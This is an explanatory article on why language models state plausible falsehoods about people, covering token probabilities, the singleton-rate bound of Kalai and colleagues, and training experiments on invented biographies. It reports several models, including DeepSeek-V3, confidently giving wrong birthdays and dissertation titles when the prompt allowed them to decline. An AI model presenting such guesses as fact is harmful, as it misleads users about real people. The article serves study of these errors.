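# Statistical likelihood and factual truth in what language models say about people

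## How an answer about a person can be likely and still false

A language model is a computer program that estimates which text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, and people use them to look up facts about other people, such as a date of birth, an employer or a criminal record. The answers are usually fluent and specific, but sometimes false. Researchers use the term *hallucination* for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, calls hallucinations a fundamental challenge for all large language models.

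"Identity" here includes facts that single out a person or belong to their history, such as birth date, work, family and criminal record. It also includes attributes the person shares with a group, such as gender, nationality or religion, which a model can guess from as little as a first name. Errors of both kinds arise because training makes a model good at producing likely text, and a likely sentence about a person can be untrue.

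### From a prompt to an answer

Models handle text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes their main training task as predicting the next token from the tokens before it. Given the prompt "X was born on", a model turns the text into numbers and passes them through a neural network, which computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Month names, numerals and the word "the" get most of the probability, and "bicycle" gets almost none.

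The software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers. The software adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the computation again for the next one. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture at MIT, describes a basic chatbot as this predictor applied repeatedly.

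The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Suppose X's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and the model gives each month a probability of 1/12 and then each day of the chosen month 1/31. "March 10" then has a probability of 1/372, or about 0.27%. Neither step is odd, because a reader would expect a month after "born on" and a numeral after "March".

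Published figures for real people are older but show the same thing. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave BERT, a model Google released in 2018, sentences with one word missing. BERT fills in blanks rather than writing from left to right, but like models that do, it assigns a probability to every candidate word. The percentages below are calculated by treating the published log probabilities as natural logarithms.

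| Sentence | BERT's five most probable words | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in … | Rome 17%, Florence 17%, Naples 15%, Milan 9%, Bologna 8% | Florence |
| Adolphe Adam died in … | Paris 61%, London 3%, Vienna 3%, Berlin 2%, Brussels 2% | Paris |
| Paul Toungui is a … by profession | lawyer 33%, journalist 9%, teacher 7%, doctor 5%, physician 2% | politician |
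| Gordon Scholes is a member of the … political party | Labour 27%, Conservative 20%, Green 9%, Liberal 6%, Labor 6% | Labor |

The candidates for Conti's birthplace are all Italian cities, and those for Toungui's profession are all professions. Petroni and colleagues found that, in general, even when BERT predicted the wrong word, it was mostly a word of the right type. Such errors are hard to spot because a reader who does not already know Toungui's profession has no reason to doubt "lawyer".

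The probabilities come from *pretraining*, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Training on a page that gives X's birthday as 4 May therefore raises the probability of "4 May", whether or not the page is right. OpenAI points out that the statements in this text have no "true" or "false" labels, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language.

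The result is a *base model*. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called *post-training*, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Post-training shifts the probabilities, and one of its aims is to make false statements rarer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the rate of such statements has fallen substantially since the early models, though the most advanced ones still make them.

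### Probability of the text, probability of the claim

The probability of a text is easy to confuse with the probability of a claim. The first is how likely a model is to produce that exact string of tokens after a given prompt. The second is how likely the claim is to be true, given the available evidence.

Suppose a language model is asked for a person's unrecorded birthday, and the evidence gives no hint of the date. The 365 possible dates (leaving out 29 February) are then equally likely, so any date the model gives has about a 0.27% chance of being right and a 99.73% chance of being wrong. Yet the probability that the model will answer with some date can be close to 100%, because a date usually follows "was born on" in ordinary writing.

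A true sentence can also be unlikely. If every token in a true twenty-token sentence has a probability of one half, the sentence has a probability of about one in a million. Its facts may be beyond dispute, but there were many other ways to write them. The row for Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, is a small example. His party spells its name "Labor", and BERT put 6% on that spelling and 27% on "Labour". A reader would take both words to make roughly the same claim, but the model assigned them separate probabilities and the test accepted only one.

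Text probability can also lead a model to a wrong answer when the right answer is fully determined. A message in a simple letter-substitution cipher, for example, has exactly one correct decoding. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, decoded such messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable sequence of words. The task did not involve people, but the same bias towards probable text applies when the true fact about someone is unusual.

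Likelihood and truth are still related. In their tests of BERT, Petroni and colleagues found that the higher the probability of its first choice, the more often that choice was correct. Adolphe Adam's place of death fits this pattern, with one city at 61% and no other above 3%. *Calibration* is the agreement between the probabilities that a model states or implies and how often its statements turn out to be true. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days that had a 30% forecast.

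A calibrated model can still give false answers. If a person's birthday is unrecorded, a model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, because each date is right one time in 365. If the software then draws one date and prints it without its probability, the reader sees an unqualified statement that is wrong 364 times in 365.

### Three wrong birthdays and three wrong dissertations

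In the best-known illustration, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for the day and month, and only if known. On three attempts in May 2025, the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Blind guessing would rarely have done better, since three different dates picked at random include the right one less than 1% of the time. The model's mistake was to give a date at all when the prompt allowed it not to.

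The researchers also asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three are plausible titles for a computer science thesis, but they are all wrong, and so are the years. The dissertation dates from 2001.

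These anecdotes are about one man, so they can't show how often the error happens. They do show that it happens with widely used models and simple questions. Because the three birthdays differ, a reader can tell that at least two are wrong without looking up the date.

Language models can get birthdays wrong even though they almost never misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text and birthdays don't. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, a program learns to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples would teach it to read a pet's birthday from its picture. A model has to memorise birthdays, so in theory it will have trouble with facts that appear only once in its training data.

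### Memory, sources and declining to answer

A model's *parametric memory* is what it can state from its trained weights alone, without looking anything up. Its coverage is very uneven. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to give the birth dates of public figures, who were divided into four groups by how often their names appear in a large collection of web text. GPT-4 was right for 99% of the most-mentioned group and 23% of the least-mentioned group, while GPT-3.5 was right for 99% and 9%. Every person in the test had a birth date on Wikipedia, so a program that searched the web could have scored close to 100% in every group. These models did not search and had only their weights, which hold little information about a date that rarely appears in the training text.

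The alternative is a *grounded answer*, whose claims are supported by a source that the system consulted. Many current chatbots can search for documents before they answer, which changes the problem but does not remove it.

A model can also decline to answer, which is called *abstention*. "I don't know" is another possible string of tokens alongside the 365 dates, and the model produces it only if training has made it probable enough after that kind of question. Models differ widely in how often they decline. *NameBERT* (2026) used the 1,041 questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, whose answer is a person's name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined about 60% of them, and GPT-4o answered 33.6% correctly. These figures do not show which model had the better memory, because a model that rarely declines makes more guesses, and some of them are correct.

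### Four kinds of error

False statements about people take several forms, and a test that catches one can miss another.

A *wrong attribute* is a false detail about a real person whom the model has otherwise identified correctly. In the birth-date test of *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 gave 16 November 1960 for the Dutch cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on 14 December 1960. The year was right, so checking the answer against Hanegraaf's racing career would not have revealed the error.

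An *invented biography* describes events, or a whole life, with no basis in any record. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined three models' descriptions of meetings that never took place between historical figures. The two people's names rarely appeared in the same training document, so the models had probably not copied the meetings from a mistaken source.

The phrasing of a question may encourage such inventions. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms, events and works and asked six models about them. The models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, which presumes that it exists. The benchmark does not cover people, so it offers only an analogy, but "Where did X study?" similarly presumes that X studied somewhere.

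In a *namesake error*, a model gives one person the facts of another with the same or a similar name. Each fact may be true of the other person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark of historical sources on the Mongol world, includes five pairs of different people with identical names. Five models had to decide from the names alone whether each pair was one person or two, and none got any pair right. The test is small, and it is hard by construction because identical names can't be used to tell two people apart. Dates, relatives and political setting could be used to do so, but the models did not have that information.

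In the last kind, the *group-based guess*, a model assigns an attribute to a person because it is common among people with similar visible features. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, looked at BERT's answers about the native language of French-speaking actors. BERT answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and English for Annick Alane. Names carry information about where people come from, and models learn the association from their training text. But *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) notes that migration and international marriage make a name a poorer guide to nationality than it once was.

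Group-based guesses also make correct answers harder to interpret. Poerner and colleagues imagine a quiz contestant who answers "French" for Marais and "Italian" for Ceccaldi. The contestant scores 50%, but anyone who heard both answers would doubt that the first came from knowledge of Marais.

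## Why theory predicts errors on facts recorded only once

If a person's birthday is missing from a model's training text, the model can only guess it, and the guess will nearly always be wrong. How often a model has to guess depends on how much the text left out. Nobody can look that up, but Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed how to estimate it from the text itself. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model's rate of false statements cannot fall far below the share of training facts that occur exactly once. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and sometimes decline to answer.

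Both proofs deal with *arbitrary facts*, which a model cannot work out from any rule or pattern in its training text. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model writes the whole sentence this way, choosing a name, dish, restaurant and day that fit together, the result will almost always be false. Birthdays are also arbitrary facts, but sums are not, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new numbers.

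### From writing to a yes-or-no question

Kalai and colleagues first consider the task of labeling a given text as valid or false, which looks easier than writing. They prove that a model must make errors when it writes if its probabilities are a poor guide to whether a text is valid.

The test for the labelling task is half valid texts, drawn from the training distribution, and half false ones, picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. The model itself serves as the classifier. If it gives a text a probability above a fixed cut-off, the label is "valid", and otherwise the label is "error". The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is then:

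err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- E is the set of plausible texts that contain a falsehood, V is the set of valid ones, and |E| and |V| are the sizes of these sets.
- err is the model's error rate, that is, the probability that a text it writes belongs to E.
- err_iiv (short for "is it valid") is the share of test items that get the wrong label.
- δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training distribution that consists of those same texts.

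The proof covers the two ways a label can be wrong. In one, a false text lands above the cut-off. The model then writes that text with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv, which is where the 2 comes from.

Valid texts can also fall below the cut-off. If such texts make up much of the training distribution and δ is small, a similar share of the model's output must also fall below it. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts can fill only a little of that share, at most |V|/|E|, and false texts make up the rest.

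A single unseen birthday shows how tight the bound can be. It has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the test and right on the other half, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

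Adding questions doesn't change the form of the bound. |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any one question, and |E| becomes the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question.

### Why training keeps δ small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss with a very simple change.

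Suppose the texts above the cut-off make up 70% of the training distribution but only 60% of the model's output, so that δ is 0.1. If we multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a common factor s and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.1 at s = 1. The slope's magnitude is δ, and because the slope is negative, raising s slightly lowers the loss. A model with this gap has therefore not reached a minimum, and further training should close the gap. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, at least approximately.

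A small δ is a much weaker condition than full calibration because it requires agreement at only one cut-off. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of 0 without distinguishing true texts from false ones. Kalai and Vempala's original proof uses a fuller definition, which compares the model's probabilities with the training distribution at many probability levels.

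A poorly calibrated model can have a low training loss and still make few errors. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Fewer than 1% of its outputs are false, yet its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most the logarithm of 100, or less than 7 bits per document, which is a small increase for a long document. But this model is badly calibrated, and further training would soon make it write "yay" less often.

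Some evidence suggests that real base models are calibrated. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Kalai and Vempala point out that those tests measured confidence in the options A to D, which is different from calibration in free writing.

### Counting what the training text left out

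The next step uses a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet in the catch is 20/100, or 20%.

This works because the next butterfly caught is in nearly the same position as one removed at random from the catch. The removed butterfly's species is missing from the other 99 exactly when it was the only specimen, which happens 20% of the time. The method estimates what statisticians call the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything not yet in the sample.

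The estimate works for any distribution, however uneven, and is accurate for large samples. According to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, an estimate from a sample of 100 million has a 99% probability of being within 0.06 percentage points of the true missing mass.

For a language model, each butterfly corresponds to a training example that states a person's birthday, and each species corresponds to a person. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the training data. It estimates how often a new question drawn from the same distribution will be about a fact that is not in the training data.

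### The bound for arbitrary facts

The theorem describes an idealised world. Each question has one correct answer, which chance has picked from a list of equally likely candidates, independently of all other questions. "I don't know" also counts as valid. The training data contain N examples and no errors, though some examples may decline to answer. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

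err ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses, which are the correct date and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof relies on the fact that a model's output cannot reflect an answer absent from its training data, so those answers can be treated as if they were chosen at random after training. No classifier can then be expected to do better than a coin toss on such questions in the labelling test. These questions add about half the missing mass to err_iiv, and the factor of 2 restores the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

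If a dataset has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data, the singleton rate is 0.20. The second term is 2/364 = 0.0055, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000 = 0.0146. The model's error rate is therefore at least 0.18 − δ. The table shows the same calculation for other values of N, with the singleton rate still at 0.20 and δ at 0.

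| Birthday statements | Sampling term | Minimum error rate | Rate within reach of a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | none | 61% |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With 1,000 statements the formula gives a lower bound of −2.22, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative. The theorem is only useful for large data sets, but the training data of language models are certainly large.

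The last column comes from the second half of the theorem. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that memorises every birthday in the data, guesses at random for everyone else and declines to answer as often as the training examples do. With 99% probability, its error rate is no higher than the figure in that column. For 100 million statements, this upper bound is close to the lower bound for all calibrated models, so the singleton rate is close to the true minimum.

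Kalai and Vempala's original bound was much weaker for a case like this. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, instead of 2/364. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound would be above zero only if more than 82% of the statements were singletons. It suits facts with very many false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

### Einstein and the obituary

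Albert Einstein's birthday appears in many biographies and encyclopaedias, so a training set could lack most of these pages and still contain the date. A private person's birthday may appear only in an obituary, and a training set without that page would not contain the date.

Singletons matter because their number indicates how many similar facts are missing from the data. Where many people have one obituary in the data, many others have none. The theorem does not show that a model must get the birthday in this obituary wrong. The memorising method in the last column of the table gets every singleton right, and all its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw.

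The birth-date test in *Embers of Autoregression* suggests that real models have trouble with facts that appear only a few times in their training data. But errors from this kind of forgetting are in addition to the minimum error rate in the theorem.

The singleton rate is also a share of statements, not people. Suppose a data set has ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and one about each of two people with obituaries. The singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three people are singletons. Kalai and colleagues do not make this distinction when they write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The minimum of 18% in the example applies to questions asked about as often as the training text discusses each person. Someone who asks mainly about private individuals should expect a much higher error rate.

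Models can also make errors on facts recorded many times. When the singleton rate is 0, the bound sets no minimum error rate, but errors can still have other causes. The best-known case is references to books and articles. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most references occur many times, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent them. Yet models have often done so. Both papers suggest that the cause may lie in the models themselves, for example because they have too little capacity to store so many titles.

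A trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two, shows how a poor design can cause errors whatever the data. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts from "out of" alone, so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair, even with unlimited training text.

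### Why clean data would not be enough

The theorem assumes that every training example is valid, so the errors it predicts do not come from false training data. Models also repeat errors from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues list this as a separate cause. Correcting a wrong birthday on a web page helps with that birthday, but not with birthdays that appear on no page.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem either. If the text declines to answer a certain question 10% of the time, a calibrated model learns to decline it about 10% of the time and to answer it otherwise, whether or not it has seen the answer. The model would need to learn to decline when its own training data lack the fact, but the people who wrote the examples could not know which facts would be missing.

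More data would help only if it turned singletons into repeated facts faster than it added new singletons. Kalai and Vempala note that many collections follow a power law, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. In such collections, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate pages from training data, which leaves some facts with fewer mentions than they had on the web.

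### How well the assumptions fit real people

For facts about people, the least realistic assumption is that the unseen answers are random. The day and month of birth are roughly random, but names carry information about nationality, language and era that a model can use. Suppose 80% of people with a certain surname are Italian and 20% are Swiss. A calibrated model that draws its answers in these proportions will be wrong about 32% of the time, and one that always answers "Italian" will be wrong 20% of the time. Both error rates are far below the 99.7% for an unseen birthday.

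Kalai and Vempala allow for mild patterns of this kind. Their general bound includes a number r, which compares the most likely unseen fact with the average one. When all unseen facts are equally likely, r is 1. As patterns grow stronger, r rises and the bound weakens until it no longer gives a useful minimum error rate, as happens with nationality or religion. Their own example is people who eat the same lunch every day. A model may well make fewer false statements about them because it can learn their habits. The remaining errors fall on people who differ from others with similar names, such as the Swiss in the example.

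The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it does not hold. Kalai and Vempala point out that prompts can change the error rate in either direction. A model may have nothing to invent if the prompt already contains the fact, but a prompt asking for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami" has no true answer.

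Some features of real text might lower the minimum error rate. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, and they acknowledge that models may make fewer errors when a document contains several. Kalai and colleagues report that the results of later controlled training experiments largely agree with the theory.

The minimum applies only to calibrated models, and this is its most important restriction. Post-training may make a model less calibrated, which can be an improvement for factual questions.

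### Whether false statements are inevitable

Several papers claim that language models will always make some false statements. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached this conclusion by diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Their proof does not depend on training data or calibration.

We can number all possible models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number all possible questions too. We then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, and a small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. The list can include every model that runs within a reasonable time, so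 no improvement in design or training can prevent these errors.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on birthdays. It shows that for any list of models, there is some set of correct answers that every model on the list gets at least partly wrong. The answers people care about need not be such a set. A fixed table of birthdays isn't one, because a program that looks up the table gets every birthday right.

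A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make errors in practice. If those questions together make up a millionth of what users ask, few people will ever see an error. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in its title. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that a model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, will eventually produce a false statement, so the useful question is how often it does.

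Xu and colleagues also count anything other than the single correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reply with a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never makes a false statement, so it never hallucinates in the usual sense of presenting a plausible falsehood as fact, although it does so constantly under the definition of Xu and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues' reply succeeds on the usual definition, and their preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Despite the "must" in their title, Kalai and Vempala had already written that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

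Under the bound, a model can avoid the minimum error rate by abstaining. Suppose 90% of the training responses to a birthday question give a date and 10% decline to answer. A model that always declines puts all its output above the cut-off, on a response that makes up only 10% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.9. Since 2·err_iiv is also 0.9, the two cancel out. The model makes no errors because it has stopped imitating the training text. Post-training can teach a model to decline selectively, though it may also reward guessing, depending on how developers score the answers.

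### Valid output against full coverage

The database with a calculator avoids false statements by leaving most questions unanswered. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies whether a model can avoid invalid output and still be able to produce everything valid. The paper calls the first property consistency and the second breadth. A model that only writes "I am a language model" is perfectly consistent but has almost no breadth.

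In their setting, a learner sees texts drawn at random from an unknown "language", the infinite set of all valid texts. The learner knows a list of candidate languages that includes the right one. The researchers proved that for most interesting lists, no model in a very broad class can achieve both properties, even as the number of examples grows without limit. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that a model that only has to be consistent can succeed for any list of candidates.

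A toy example with numbers instead of texts shows the difficulty. Suppose that at most one whole number is invalid, and a learner sees only valid ones. If 1,003 has not appeared so far, it may be invalid, or it may just not have appeared yet. The learner risks either producing an invalid number by including 1,003 or missing a valid one by leaving it out. Later examples may show that 1,003 is valid, but infinitely many other numbers will always remain unseen.

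The learner can achieve both properties for any list of candidates if it also sees invalid texts labelled as such. In the toy case, someone would eventually tell it which number is invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for post-training with human feedback, which shows a model what not to write. But their theorem guarantees success only in the long run, and people can give feedback on only a small fraction of the false statements a model might make.

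Later work looks at compromises between the two properties. Kalavasis and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei that eventually stops producing invalid output and still covers a substantial part of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists of candidates, a higher error rate does not increase breadth, and leaves open whether it does for others. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires a model to cover valid texts in good time. It finds that errors do make breadth possible under this requirement, and that a model can keep them rare but not avoid them completely.

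These results apply to facts about people only by analogy. The proofs need an infinite language, while the birthdays of everyone alive make a finite list, which a learner could in principle see in full. Until it has, the singleton theorem is more relevant, because it applies to a fixed amount of data and gives a numerical bound. But a model faces a similar choice with birthdays. It can give one for everyone and get many wrong, or give only those it has good evidence for and leave many people out.

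## Training experiments with invented people

The singleton theorem of Kalai and colleagues depends on how often each fact occurs in the training data. Outsiders can't see a commercial chatbot's training data, so they can't count this. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing people. They use a program to generate names, assign each one a birthday, a university and an employer, and write biographies from these records. They then train a model on the biographies and check its answers against the records. Since the people exist nowhere else, the researchers know exactly which facts about them the training data contained and how often each appeared.

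Later experiments adapted a method from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. A typical biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Their program drew most attributes randomly and independently, so a person's name doesn't help predict their birth date, which could be any of 67,200. These are arbitrary facts in the theory's sense.

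These experiments can establish cause and effect. If researchers change only the share of facts that occur once in the training data, a consistent change in the model's errors must come from that share. It is less clear how far the results apply to deployed systems, because many of the models are small and the records are much tidier than the web, where sources contradict each other and a surname is often a clue to nationality.

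### Changing the share of facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory directly. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone and need so little compute that thousands can be trained. At this stage they used real film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year.

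To control the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns gave each record a random number of copies and drew 10,000 training records from the pool. Singletons were rare when a few records had very many copies, but nearly every record in the sample could be a singleton when the copies were spread more evenly. Each trained model then generated 10,000 records, and any record missing from the full list of true ones counted as false.

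The share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. The theorem's lower bound can still hold when the error rate is only half the singleton rate, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns then made the models less calibrated on purpose. A small example shows why this can help. Suppose two film records share a director and nothing else. After writing the director's name, a bigram model cannot use the film it started with, so it may continue with the genre and year of the other one. If each record counts once, the model mixes them up half the time. If one record counts twice, the model chooses it two times in three at the start and two times in three after the director's name, and the share of mixed records falls to 44%. If it counts ten times, the share is 17%. The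 model's probabilities no longer match how common the two records are, but it writes fewer false records.

The researchers kept the singleton rate fixed and gave extra weight to a random subset of the 5,000 training records. Giving extra weight to 312 records, or about 6%, halved the share of false output in some settings but made calibration much worse. The effect was greatest where singletons were common. Giving every record the same extra weight changed nothing, because the proportions stayed the same.

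A later replication, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker effect using invented facts about who ate what and where. Repeating some of these facts reduced false statements only modestly, and repeating more did not always help more. False statements became more frequent as the researchers added more random noise to the model's counts. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it shifts probability towards facts in the data.

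The noise imitates *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any single training example. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared a total of 15 times in training. Under the strictest privacy settings, it learned none, even those that appeared 900 times. In separate tests on Wikipedia articles, models trained with differential privacy made more false statements, rather than just omitting what they had failed to learn. Preventing a model from memorising a person's record may therefore not prevent it from making claims about that person.

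### Repeating biographies in larger models

Miao and Kearns next took four existing models, two versions of Google's T5 and two of GPT-2, and *fine-tuned* them (trained them further on a smaller data set) on 10,000 biographies of invented people. Each biography gave the person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and wrote fewer false biographies.

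At a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training reduced the smallest T5 model's false statements by about 40%, but it made both GPT-2 models worse. The GPT-2 models improved, by 8–10%, only when the repetition came at the start of training. Repetition at both the start and the end helped none of the four models. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure does not reliably predict what repetition would do for them.

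The 40% also refers to text the model generated without being given a person's name. Miao and Kearns separately measured how accurately the model completed prompts for facts about a named person, such as a birthday. That accuracy stayed at roughly its level before the repetition, while a model trained without repetition kept improving. They warn that a model may produce the repeated facts more often when it generates text freely. It could then make fewer false statements by generating more text about the people in those facts, without becoming more accurate about anyone else.

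### How knowledge and confident errors appear together

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a small language model throughout its training on biographies of 64,000 invented people. The model had 44 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. For each person, the researchers reserved some sentence templates for testing, so the model could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences.

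Learning had three stages. In the first, the model learned which answers were possible and how common they were. The data contained 800 birthplaces, so the model gave each city a probability of about 1/800, whoever the person was. At this stage a model can write a normal sentence about someone's birthplace, but the city will almost always be wrong.

Performance then stayed at this level for a period nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. One explanation is that a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the facts belong to that person. In the third stage, the model gradually learned the facts about each individual.

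The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. The best it could do for them was to keep giving every city a probability of 1/800. But when it began to learn facts about the people in its data, it also began to favour particular cities for the unseen people. It was less confident about them than about the people in its data, but far more confident than it should have been.

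Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" only for these overconfident predictions, although a model can hallucinate in the usual sense from the first stage on. Overconfidence hardly changes the error rate for strangers, but it can make the errors harder to notice. A model on the plateau would probably name three different cities if asked three times, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. An overconfident model is more likely to repeat the same wrong city.

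How often a person appeared in the training data mattered here too. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" each appeared eight times as often as each of the others. The trained model was confident and correct about the celebrities but was right about the others only roughly half the time.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the 64,000-person model on new people. Within a few hundred training steps, it lost much of its knowledge of the original people while learning very little about the new ones. The more new people there were, the greater the loss. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on people the model had already seen did not cause this kind of loss, and in the celebrity experiment it raised accuracy on the less frequent people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

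The three stages also appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters, but the researchers ran the fine-tuning tests only on the small model. Commercial models are far larger, so these tests alone cannot show how much those models would forget.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had already studied a similar problem in a larger model, Google's PaLM 2-S. They used real facts because they were concerned that invented ones might give different results, so they first had to test which facts the model could already recall. They collected 170 answers to each question, varying the example questions in the prompt and taking both the most probable answer and random draws. A fact counted as unknown if none of the answers was right. When asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, the model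 gave "film director" and "actor" among its most probable answers. The correct answer, "journalist", came up only in random draws, so the fact counted as weakly known.

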